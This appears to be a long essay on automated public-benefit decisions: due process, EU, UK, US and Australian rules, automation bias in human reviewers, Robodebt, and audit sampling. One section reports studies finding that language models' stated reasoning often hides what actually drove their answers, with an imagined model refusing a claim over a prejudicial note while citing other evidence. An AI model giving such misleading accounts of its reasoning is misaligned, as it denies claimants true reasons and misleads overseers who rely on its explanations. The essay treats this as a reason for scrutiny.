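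Citron recommends that every system keep an audit trail, a record of the facts and rules it applied at each step. She also wants hearing officers to explain in detail why they relied on a computer's finding. An audit trail would solve most of the woman's problem, because Colorado's system ran on rules. For a learned model, a complete record of the calculation might contain millions of numbers and still not give her a usable reason. Coglianese and Lehr acknowledge this difficulty and consider it a more serious due process question than accuracy. Besides rulemaking, they suggest that neutral statistical experts review the system.

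### Who pays to find the mistake

Citron thinks the *Mathews* test undervalues such experts. In economic terms, a safeguard is worth having in one case if *rL* > *C*, where *r* is how much it reduces the chance of a wrongful loss, *L* is the size of the loss and *C* is the cost of the safeguard. Suppose an expert charged $200,000 to work out why a program stopped a woman's $15,000 in benefits. Even if the expert were certain to save her benefits, a court looking only at her case would find the cost too high.

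But the program also decides other people's cases. If the expert finds a coding error that has wrongly stopped benefits for 300 people, correcting it saves them $4.5 million, more than 22 times the expert's fee. The agency pays the expert once, whereas it would pay for an ordinary hearing for each new person. Citron therefore argues that courts should count the benefit across all the cases the program will decide.

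This argument is persuasive when the error is in the shared code. It is weaker when a caseworker has typed one wrong date, because the expert's work would then help only one person. A machine-learning model is also harder to repair than the systems Citron had in mind, since retraining it to correct one group's results can change another's. The agency would have to test the model again after each correction, so future corrections would also cost money.

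### Whether a language model can write the reasons

A language model could write each claimant a clear letter about their own medical records, which Idaho failed to do. *Goldberg* requires the official to state reasons to show that the decision rests on the law and the evidence. The Social Security Act separately requires an unfavourable disability decision to discuss the evidence and give reasons in understandable language. A letter can appear to meet these requirements but give reasons that had nothing to do with the decision. VA's letters to survivors failed more obviously because they left out findings that the law required.

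The risk of an inaccurate explanation depends on who decides. If an examiner refuses the warehouse worker's claim and a model drafts the letter from her notes, she can correct the draft and adopt the reasons as her own. If a statistical model produces a score and a language model explains it, the explanation is a guess unless the system also supplies the factors behind the score. If the language model decides the claim itself, its explanation might be accurate, but experiments give reason to doubt it.

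In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. In a disability file, an old note calling the worker "demanding" could act as the hint. The model might refuse his claim because of the note, then write a letter giving his scan as the reason.

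In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), also at Anthropic, looked inside a model while it added 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When they asked the model how it had reached 95, it described carrying the one, the standard method taught in school. The answer was correct, but the model had not used that method.

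Other tests found fewer problems. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether one film came out before another and then the reverse, without planting hints. They looked for cases in which a model justified the same answer to both questions. The rate was 13 per cent for GPT-4o mini and 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. A consistent answer can still have a false explanation, so this test would miss some of what Chen and colleagues were looking for.

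All these models are now old and none of the tests involved benefit claims, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often a current model would misstate its reasons for refusing a claim. They are still good evidence that an agency cannot treat a fluent explanation as a record of how the model decided.

People also give reasons that did not influence them, and American courts seldom inquire into what went on in an official's mind. A court might therefore accept a machine-written letter if the evidence supported its reasons. But an agency can check software, unlike an official, by running the same claim again. If the letter says that the worker lost because he sat through a 45-minute physiotherapy session, staff can remove that record and see whether the result changes. If it does not, the session was not necessary to the decision, and the letter is misleading unless it also gives other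 grounds that would have been enough. Staff could also remove the note calling him "demanding". If the result then changed, the agency would know that the decision depended on the note, which it could not lawfully give as a reason.

### European and British rules on automated decisions

Due process does not always require a person to make the first decision, but some newer laws directly address whether a person must be involved. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Under the first two exceptions, people can at least ask for human intervention, give their view and contest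 the decision.

A benefits agency would normally rely on a law to authorise automated decisions, so its country's parliament has to set the safeguards. Germany's general law on administrative procedure, for example, allows full automation only where a legal provision permits it and officials have no discretion. Stricter conditions apply to health data, which most disability files contain.

The word "solely" seemed to exclude software that only advises. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed that exception in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, which argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have had no remedy against the company that knew how the score was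 calculated.

The judgment concerned two separate companies, so it is less clear how it applies when one agency both produces a score and decides the claim. An agency whose officials almost always follow the software would still have reason to worry. In February 2025 the same court ruled in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria that people can demand an intelligible explanation of how a system used their data to reach a result. A company cannot meet that duty by handing over a complex formula. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to clarify when automated decisions are allowed.

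The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but has since replaced it. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the law has moved from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards. The change took effect on 5 February 2026 and does not apply to earlier decisions. An organisation must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

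The stricter rule still applies to decisions that use sensitive data, according to Chambers' *Key provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. Health records count as sensitive, so a British agency could not fully automate the warehouse worker's claim just by offering him a review. It would generally need either his explicit consent or both a law authorising the decision and a substantial public interest.

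Much depends on what counts as "meaningful" human involvement. *Humans in the lead* (2026), guidance written by the London innovation body LOTI with the law firm Shoosmiths, advises that review must be competent, timely and more than a token gesture. The UK's data protection regulator consulted on new guidance until 29 May 2026, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*. Ministers can also make regulations about which kinds of involvement count, which could strengthen or weaken the test.

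### Rules that cover software which only advises

The EU's AI Act regulates the system as well as the decision. It classes software that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits as high-risk, with narrow exceptions, even if an official makes the final decision. Developers must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, watch for automation bias, override its output and stop it. The agency using it must give these overseers the necessary training and authority. The Act does not require someone to examine every claim. These duties were to apply in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027.

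US federal guidance also covers software that advises. The White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. It defines AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on someone's rights or access to government services. It presumes that AI used to decide benefit claims is high-impact.

Agencies had until April 2026 to test these systems, assess their effects, train the staff who operate them and arrange suitable human oversight. They must also offer affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or seriously impede the agency's work. Claimants probably could not sue to enforce the memorandum, which instructs agencies, but they could still bring a due process claim.

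| Rule | What triggers it | What a person must be able to do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A solely automated decision with significant effects, including a score on which the decider draws strongly | Intervene, hear the person's view and reconsider, or provide whatever safeguards an authorising law sets | In force since 2018; rewording proposed in 2025 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Intervene when asked and consider a challenge | In force since 5 February 2026 |
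| EU AI Act | A high-risk system, including most that assess benefit eligibility | Understand, override and stop the system | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | AI output that is a principal basis for a significant decision | Oversee the system and review harmful decisions where appropriate | Compliance deadline passed in April 2026; waivers possible |

If a law applies only when no person is involved in a decision, an agency has an incentive to add one. Suppose a UK official confirms 300 automated refusals a day, spending about a minute and a half on each. If that counted as meaningful involvement, the claimants would lose the UK safeguards for automated decisions even though nobody had read their files. The American memorandum and the AI Act are harder to avoid this way because both can apply even when an official signs every decision.

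## Whether a human reviewer catches the machine's mistakes

Laws that require human involvement in automated decisions assume that the person involved will notice when the software is wrong. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) compared that assumption with research on how people use automated advice and concluded that people usually cannot provide the oversight these policies require.

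### Green's argument

Green collected 41 laws, bills, guidance and other official documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions that software makes alone, 14 stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. Agencies can get round a restriction on solely automated decisions by adding a token signature. Discretion helps only if officials know when to overrule the software, and Green found that people tend to reject its good advice and accept its bad advice. None of the seven policies that called for meaningful involvement defined it.

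Much of his evidence came from policing and the courts, before language models were in common use. Police in London believed a facial recognition system's matches about three times as often as the matches were right. American judges often made the opposite mistake, overriding recommendations to release defendants, and they were harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Explanations sometimes made people trust wrong advice more, and training reduced automation bias without removing it. But child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of a screening tool's errors.

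Green also objects that oversight policies make bad systems look acceptable. An agency can promote software as more accurate than people, then answer complaints about its mistakes by pointing to the official who checks it. If something goes wrong, the agency can blame that official. Detroit police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the investigators, although the chief had said the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

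This complaint depends largely on the evidence about reviewers, because an agency would be right to rely on officials who caught most errors. Green adds that even perfect reviewers could not fix a system whose purpose is unjust. That point applies better to police surveillance than to a disability test that Congress wrote.

He wants an agency to show by experiment that its reviewers can do what it expects of them, and to get public approval before it uses the software. He does not want to remove people from decisions.

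### Experiments with wrong advice

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the recent experiment closest to a benefit claim. The researchers recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for food stamps (SNAP) but do not decide claims. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions, such as whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. Thirty-one worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with each question. The researchers controlled whether each suggestion was right or wrong.

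The table gives the percentage of correct answers to the 35 questions that came with a wrong suggestion for at least some caseworkers.

| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75 | 85 | 30 |
| Medium (11) | 54 | 79 | 22 |
| Hard (20) | 22 | 68 | 13 |
| All 35 | 38 | 73 | 19 |

A wrong suggestion from the chatbot halved the caseworkers' accuracy. It did most damage on easy questions, which most caseworkers could answer unaided, though there were only four of these. The caseworkers' estimates of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no relation to its actual accuracy (a correlation of 0.04, where 1 would be a perfect match). They also ignored some good advice, answering only 76 per cent of questions correctly when the chatbot was right at least 96 per cent of the time. Even so, the suggestions raised average accuracy on the full test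 from 49 to 70 per cent.

Another experiment tested whether it matters if the machine's score is too low or too high. *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study of more than 1,300 Greek teachers. Each marked a piece of work in their own subject that already had a score of 5 out of 10. The researchers told some teachers that the score came from AI and others that it came from a colleague. The correct mark was 8 for some pieces and 2 for others.

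When the initial score was too low, the teachers' final marks were 22 per cent further from the correct mark if they thought the score came from AI rather than a colleague. When the score was too high, where they thought it came from made no significant difference. The teachers rated AI as less fair and less competent than a colleague, but they still deferred to its harsh marks. An undeserved low mark resembles a wrongful denial of benefits, which is the error that hurts claimants most and the one human review is mainly supposed to catch. If claims officials behave like the teachers, they will be worst at correcting wrongful denials.

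Other research suggests that professionals do better than these results imply. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. When experts did tasks similar to their usual work, the bias was much weaker or absent. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US Military Academy were less prone to automation bias than members of the public.

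Expertise therefore probably does protect against mistakes, but the Greek teachers deferred to AI even though they were experts doing a familiar task. Deference was strongest among the younger and more technically confident teachers, the kind of people an agency might choose to supervise its software.

### Why reviewers miss mistakes

Automation bias takes two forms. A person may do nothing because the software gave no warning, as when the VA rater apparently relied on a summary sheet that left out a blood pressure reading. Or she may follow wrong advice despite evidence against it. Effort partly explains this bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels that AI had suggested. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work, and people who liked AI also corrected fewer. An agency can make the problem worse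 if its software requires one click to accept a refusal but four screens of forms to reverse it.

Time quotas also make mistakes harder to catch. An official who must finish 40 claims in an eight-hour day has 12 minutes for each, which is less than a second per page for a 1,000-page medical file. She has to rely on the summary whether or not she trusts it. But more time would not solve the problem entirely, since the Los Angeles caseworkers had no quota and still followed wrong suggestions.

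Sometimes a reviewer cannot see the evidence she needs to catch a mistake. The researchers asked the caseworkers not to look anything up, so the caseworkers could not compare a suggestion with the policy manual. In a real office they could, and might catch more mistakes. But a reviewer who has the evidence may not use it. The Greek teachers had a checklist showing which parts of each answer were right, and many still left harsh marks too low.

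Officials may also face consequences for disagreeing with the software, or be unable to change its result. VA once referred every override of its automated ratings to a supervisor, and Australia's planners will have no power to change a calculated disability budget. An official who wrongly overrides the software also can't blame it for the mistake, as she could if she had followed it. None of these experiments penalised disagreement, so they cannot show how strong the effect of a penalty is.

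When people do override software, they may bring in their own prejudices. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, for either a job or a loan. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done earlier in the experiment at adding numbers (for the job) or paying back money (for the loan). Some had advice from a program that favoured men and Germans, some had advice from one that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had no advice.

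Professionals who received advice from a program were no more likely to follow the fair program than the discriminatory one. Professionals without advice slightly favoured women. Those advised by the discriminatory program favoured men, so their oversight did not stop its bias. The fair program removed the gender gap but not the bias over nationality, partly because the professionals overrode it to suit their own preferences. Most would have earned more by following either program every time. In interviews afterwards, some said they saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines.

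In *Human-AI Interactions*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021) found that Dutch citizens followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype, but did not find this among 1,345 civil servants. The civil servants took part shortly after a scandal over a discriminatory algorithm used for childcare benefits, which may have made them unusually careful.

### The Philadelphia authorisations

A human check can also fail for reasons unrelated to AI. VA OIG's *Inadequate Oversight Allowed a Senior Benefits Representative to Inaccurately Authorize Thousands* (2025) concerns an employee in Philadelphia whose job was to check disability decisions before VA sent them out. VA calls people in this job the last line of defence against errors. In fiscal years 2022 to 2024, the employee authorised about 85,300 claims, 19 times the national average. Each took 4.7 minutes on average, compared with 21.1 minutes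 for others in the same job.

VA's computer system records which documents staff open. In the first half of 2024 the employee authorised about 15,600 decisions but opened only 28 claim applications. For about 300 decisions the employee opened no documents. About nine in ten of the documents the employee opened were the written decisions themselves, and someone who reads only the decision cannot tell whether VA has dealt with everything the veteran claimed.

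The inspectors examined a random sample of 32 of these decisions and found errors in 27. More than half of the 32 had procedural faults, such as a wrong label in the computer system, which did not directly affect anyone's benefits. Other errors were more serious. One veteran had claimed for sleep apnoea, and nobody had decided that part of his claim. Another received about $14,300 too much because VA had accepted an application signed by a lawyer who did not represent him. The inspectors estimated that the more serious errors led to at least $2.2 million in wrong payments over the six months. They did not examine a matching sample of decisions by slower staff, so the figures do not show how many errors a proper check would have caught.

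The employee's speed helped the Philadelphia office pass a performance target in the 2024 fiscal year. The employee accounted for 22,530 of the 67,151 claims the office completed, and its director needed roughly 66,900 for an "outstanding" rating on that measure. A district director wrote that it was "not physically possible" to authorise as many claims as the employee did and do the job properly, but local managers defended the employee.

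VA's quality reviewers normally checked three of the employee's claims a month, or about one in 800, and the employee met the standard. In October 2023 the local manager set a limit of eight to ten authorisations an hour, which the employee sometimes exceeded. The inspectors examined 32 decisions, all made after the limit was set.

A supervisor had already screened some of the team's claims for certain mistakes. Other authorisers checked those claims again because they knew they could not use the screening as an excuse if a quality reviewer found an error. This suggests people check someone else's work more carefully when they expect to be held responsible for what they miss.

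### Comparing software with people

Supporters of automation can also point to Philadelphia, where people both made the original mistakes and failed to catch them. In *Algorithm vs. Algorithm* (2022), Cary Coglianese and Alicia Lai argue that critics too often compare software with an ideal official, when real officials get tired, hold prejudices and treat similar cases differently. They think software should be judged by whether it would do better than the human process it replaces.

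Grant rates among Social Security's disability judges long ranged from 10 to 90 per cent, and differences in the cases they heard explain only part of that range. In 2017 GAO estimated that a typical claimant's chance of success could vary by as much as 46 percentage points depending on the judge, after allowing for other differences it could measure. If officials who differ that much review software's refusals, whether a claimant gets a mistake corrected will depend heavily on who receives the file.

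Coglianese and Lai are right that an imperfect system can still be an improvement, but their test is hard to apply to disability because past decisions are not a reliable record of who qualified. An agency could ask several experienced officials to decide a sample of claims separately, without seeing the software's result, and compare the software's decisions with the majority's. This would be expensive, but it would show how often the officials agreed.

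An agency should also test the software and the official together, as well as separately. Most agencies plan to use them that way, and the combination can perform differently from either alone.

### Whether adding a person makes a better system worse

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, which means the average person with AI did better than about 70 per cent of people without it. But in the 171 results that also measured the AI working alone, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.35 standard deviations.

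The same researchers had found a similar pattern in 2024, mostly with older kinds of AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) breaks down those earlier results. When the person was better than the AI at the task, the two together did better than the person alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations.

Some simple algebra explains how this happens. Let *a* be the proportion of cases the software gets right, *c* the proportion of its mistakes that the reviewer corrects, and *s* the proportion of its correct results that she spoils. Review makes the results more accurate only if

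(1 − *a*)*c* > *as*

Suppose the reviewer corrects half of the software's mistakes. If the software is right 80 per cent of the time, she improves the results as long as she overturns fewer than 12.5 per cent of its correct decisions. If it is right 95 per cent of the time, the limit falls to about 2.6 per cent. As the software improves, more of the decisions she reviews are already correct, so each override is more likely to be a mistake unless her judgement improves too.

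In the Los Angeles experiment, caseworkers answered correctly 19 per cent of the time when they saw a wrong suggestion from the chatbot, and incorrectly 27 per cent of the time when they saw a correct one. If those rates stayed the same whatever the chatbot's accuracy, the caseworkers' answers would be less accurate than the chatbot's suggestions whenever the chatbot was right more than about 41 per cent of the time.

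The review by Vaccaro and colleagues is good evidence against assuming that a human check always improves accuracy, but it does not justify removing the check from benefit claims. Results varied greatly between experiments, and AI agents did most of the searching and data extraction, with only small checks by the researchers. In most such experiments, the person also has little information that the AI lacks, whereas a claims official can telephone a warehouse worker's surgeon and ask how much the worker can lift.

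Extra information seems to explain why some judges make better decisions than algorithms. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, describes a study in which a minority of judges made better decisions about releasing defendants than the algorithm recommended. Their decisions were easier to predict from details in the case reports, such as aggravating circumstances, than other judges' decisions were, which suggests that they used those details well. Weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of whether a defendant will misbehave before trial.

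Accuracy is also the wrong measure if some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose software refuses 1,000 claims and 50 of the refusals are wrong. A reviewer reverses 25 of those 50, but also grants 30 claims that the software had rightly refused. Errors rise from 50 to 55. But if a wrongful refusal is three times as bad as a wrongful grant, the total harm falls from 150 units to 105 (25 × 3 + 30). An agency might have good reason to keep a review that made its decisions slightly less accurate, provided that reviewers could only change refusals into grants.

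### What makes a review real

The best-supported improvement is to ask the official for her own view before showing her the software's recommendation. Green cites experiments in which this helped people use automated advice better, though none involved benefit claims. Asking first takes more staff time because the official has to read the file, so an agency might do it only for claims the software would refuse, plus a random sample of the rest. If her view differs from the recommendation, another official could decide.

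Reversing the roles is another way to get an independent view. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a system in which a caseworker decides a food stamp claim and a language model then checks the file for errors before payment. Staff would still have to judge whether each warning was right. The simulation uses an assumed rate for how often they would correct a real error, so it cannot show whether they would judge warnings better than recommendations.

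The way software presents its advice also affects whether people catch its mistakes. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), participants had to choose which legal provision applied to illegal online content. Some received a recommendation with an explanation. Others used "evaluative" AI, which sets out evidence for and against the options and leaves the choice to the user. When the AI was wrong, the evaluative group chose the right provision 28 percentage points more often. For the warehouse worker, such a tool might show the surgeon's lifting limit beside the physiotherapist's note about his 45-minute session, without recommending a refusal.

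Software can also withhold advice that is likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this by replacing each inaccurate prediction with a message telling clinicians that the model was deferring to them. This reduced the harm from automation bias but led to more false negatives, or missed cases. The researchers knew which predictions were wrong, whereas a benefits agency would have to rely on the software's estimate of its own uncertainty, which might be low even when the prediction is wrong.

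There is much less evidence about time and authority. No one appears to have published an experiment that gave benefits officials different amounts of time, or different powers to overrule software, and counted the mistakes they caught. Philadelphia's experience suggests that limiting how fast officials work is not enough, because an official can wait eight minutes without opening the file. Checking which documents reviewers open would be more useful. To make disagreeing with the software no more work than agreeing, officials should be able to reverse a refusal without a supervisor's permission, and should have to write a reason whether they accept or reject the software's result.

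An agency could measure all of this with seeded test cases. It would mix old files with a known error into officials' normal work and intercept them before anyone receives a letter. Airport X-ray machines similarly insert images of weapons into pictures of real bags. Other test files should contain correct software results, so that the agency learns how many of these the officials spoil (*s*) as well as how many mistakes they correct (*c*).

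Again, there seems to be no published trial with benefit claims, but an agency could probably collect enough results to measure how well its officials do on average. If one official corrects 8 of 20 planted errors in a year, her true rate could be anywhere from about 20 to 60 per cent, which is too uncertain to judge her on. With 50 similar officials, the agency would have 1,000 results and could estimate their average rate to within about three percentage points, though only for the kinds of error it had thought to plant.

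## How appeals and audits find errors that repeat

A program with a faulty rule makes the same mistake in every case the rule covers until someone changes it, whereas an official who misreads a file harms one claimant and may get the next file right. Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts legislation, warns in its *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) of "a large volume of inaccurate decisions made in a short period". Officials who check one file at a time can correct a mistake without learning that thousands of other people have the same problem.

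### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian scheme for recovering welfare overpayments that ran from 2015 to 2020. According to Information Age's *Govt commits to automation overhaul after Robodebt*, software compared the income people reported to Centrelink, the welfare agency, with tax records, then sent letters demanding money. Centrelink sets each fortnight's benefit by what the person earned in that fortnight, but the tax records usually covered a whole year. Unless someone supplied payslips, the software divided the annual figure by 26 to estimate income for each fortnight.

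Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job and earns nothing in the other 13. She claims benefits only while she is out of work, and correctly reports no income. The software divides her A$26,000 by 26 and treats her as earning A$1,000 in every fortnight. Suppose the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. On an income of A$1,000 she would be entitled to A$150, so the software calculates that Centrelink overpaid her by A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights without work. It bills her for A$5,850, though she owes nothing.

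Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, so a test on steady earners would have found no fault. But averaging could create false debts for casual workers, students with summer jobs and anyone who had moved in or out of work. They might need payslips from several years earlier to disprove a debt.

The government carried out 681,292 of these reviews from early 2017, according to a footnote in its response to the inquiry, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Not every review led to a debt. When Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, he said the government had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion in debts from about 433,000 people.

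Victims, public servants and lawyers objected to the Robodebt scheme for years, but it ended only after the Federal Court found it unlawful in late 2019, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. In 2023 the royal commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and considered the removal of people from the process a key factor in the harm. Human involvement would have helped only if officials had asked for payslips, because an official who used the same income average would have claimed the same false debts.

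### The missing general law

The royal commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation, with a clear way for people to seek review. It also recommended that a new or existing body monitor and audit automated decisions. The government accepted all 56 of the commission's recommendations, fully or in principle, but iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reported that it had agreed only to consider the law and the auditing body.

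Australia has no general law on automated decisions, more than three years after the royal commission reported. The government consulted the public between November 2024 and January 2025 (Attorney-General's Department, *Automated Decision-Making Reform*, 2025). In July 2026 ministers were still promising to develop a framework (Australian Government, *AI Consumer safety priorities*). In September the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced her own bill, described in her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026). It would require human oversight and a power of override for high-risk decisions, and give people a right to a fast review. The bill was still before parliament in late November, according to OPAX's tracking page, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026).

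Australian agencies need express authority from Parliament before software makes a decision under a law. Software used with that authority can still apply the wrong rule, as happened with unemployment payments.

### A law that changed and software that did not

Australians on unemployment benefits usually have to apply for jobs and attend appointments. Until 2024, someone who repeatedly failed to do so could lose one week's payment, then two weeks', and then have the payment cancelled. After a cancellation, they had to wait four weeks and apply again.

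Until April 2022, the law required the government to impose these penalties if a person had no reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed the word "must" to "may", which allowed officials to decide that cancellation was the wrong response, for example if the person had missed a morning appointment but turned up later that day.

Parliament had added the question of whether cancelling a person's payment was appropriate, but nobody changed the software to include it. An official at Services Australia, which pays benefits, still decided whether a claimant had a reasonable excuse. If the official recorded that there was none, the system cancelled the payment at once, without anyone considering whether that was appropriate. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found these cancellations unlawful, even though an official had taken part in every case.

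Between April 2022 and July 2024 the system made 985 of these cancellations, affecting 964 people. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), 46 per cent of those people were First Nations people, who made up about 16 per cent of those using the employment service. Some of the 964 might have lost their payments even if an official had considered their circumstances. By December 2025 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, which was responsible for the policy, had recommended immediate compensation for 651 of the 964. It had repaid 604 people an average of about A$1,445 each.

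The mistake began with a misunderstanding inside the department. Its policy staff thought the lawyers knew that the system cancelled payments automatically, while the lawyers thought the policy staff understood what the new wording meant. Services Australia asked about the removal of "must" and said it was "critically important" to discuss the bill. The department replied that the bill was meant to support existing practice, and Services Australia raised no further concerns.

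Quality checks at both agencies missed the error. The department tested the software against its own business rules. Services Australia checked whether the law supported its decisions, but assumed that automatic cancellation was lawful. Outside lawyers noticed the error in September 2023, while advising the department on something else.

### What appeals can and cannot reveal

Many people with good cases never appeal, because they would have to know that they have lost something, suspect that the decision was wrong and have the energy to challenge it. People who were wrongly granted a benefit have no reason to appeal, so VA's inspectors had to find mistaken payments to survivors by sampling.

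A claimant may not know that software was involved. *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2026), a law article, tests the new safeguards against an imagined flawed system, starting with how citizens would find this out. From 10 December 2026, Australian privacy policies must explain significant uses of personal information in automated decisions, according to HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes*. A jobseeker could then learn that software was involved, but probably not that it was failing to apply a change in the law. The Commonwealth Ombudsman also found that letters about penalties did not explain the reasons well enough and that information about reviews was vague.

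The results of appeals are hard to interpret. In Australia's aged-care system, where an algorithm sets people's level of funding, reviewers upheld 92 decisions and changed 132, according to the website Aged Care Guide. People withdrew another 215 requests, and 102 had no legal standing. Reviewers changed 59 per cent of the decisions they ruled on, but 24 per cent of all 541 requests. As with other appeals, neither figure is an error rate. The figures also don't show whether the 132 changes came from separate mistakes by assessors or from one bad rule.

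A tribunal can correct a decision without changing the rule that produced it. From 2017, members of Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled in individual Robodebt cases that an averaged income did not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, but it kept averaging other people's income. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so later applicants could not easily find one to cite. Under the new NDIS method, reviewers will have to accept the budget formula itself.

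Courts in the United States have similar difficulties. Engstrom and Ho (2019), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, point out that people who sue usually want a remedy for their own case, which a court can order more easily than it can trace a systematic error. In Arkansas, Medicaid recipients challenged an algorithm that had replaced nurses' judgement about how many hours of care disabled people needed. Their lawyer obtained the algorithm as a 21-page printout, which was extremely difficult to scrutinise. In 2018 a court stopped the state from using the algorithm because the state had not properly told people about the change. The ruling did not settle whether the algorithm assigned the right hours.

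Agencies could learn much more from appeals than they usually do. Suppose a faulty rule wrongly cuts 1,000 people's payments, 50 of them appeal and 40 win. The agency repays those 40 and goes on underpaying the other 960. If ten tribunal members share the 50 appeals, each hears about five, scattered among hundreds of other cases, and may not notice a pattern. But the agency receives all 40 rulings, so it could record which rule each one involved, investigate any rule that kept appearing, and search its database for everyone else to whom the software had applied it. This makes repeated software errors easier to trace than officials' slips, which follow no rule that a search could find.

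Engstrom and Ho would also let a claimant ask a court to have the software corrected. Their example is Insight, the SSA program that checks judges' draft decisions. If it regularly failed to recognise balance problems in people with chronic back pain, a claimant could seek both her own benefits and a correction to the program.

### How many decisions to check

An audit can find errors that nobody has complained about. If a proportion *p* of decisions contains an error, the chance that a random sample of *n* decisions includes at least one of them is

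1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If an error affects 2 per cent of decisions, an auditor who samples 150 of them has about a 95 per cent chance of drawing at least one case. The chance of missing the error is 0.98 to the power of 150, or about 5 per cent.

| Share of decisions with the error | People affected in every 100,000 | Chance that a sample of 150 includes one | Sample needed for a 95 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
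| 10% | 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 29 |
| 2% | 2,000 | 95% | 149 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 78% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 14% | 2,995 |

To detect a rare error that affects a proportion *p* of decisions, an audit needs a sample of roughly 3 divided by *p*. This number hardly depends on how many decisions the agency makes, so a sample of 150 works as well for a million claims as for 100,000. If those 150 contain no errors, the error rate is probably below about 2 per cent, but in a programme with a million claims, up to 20,000 people could still have received a wrong decision.

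The figures in the table hold only if the auditor recognises every error she sees. If she notices only half of them, an error that affects 2 per cent of decisions is as hard to find as one that affects 1 per cent, and her chance of finding it in 150 files falls to 78 per cent. Every one of the 985 jobseeker cancellations was unlawful, so a sample of one would have contained the error, but staff who checked only whether the software had followed the agency's rules would have missed it in a sample of any size.

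In his guide to automated decisions, the Commonwealth Ombudsman advises agencies to start their tests from the legislation, and to test again whenever they modify a system. The jobseeker error arose because nobody modified the system, so agencies should also test again whenever the law changes.

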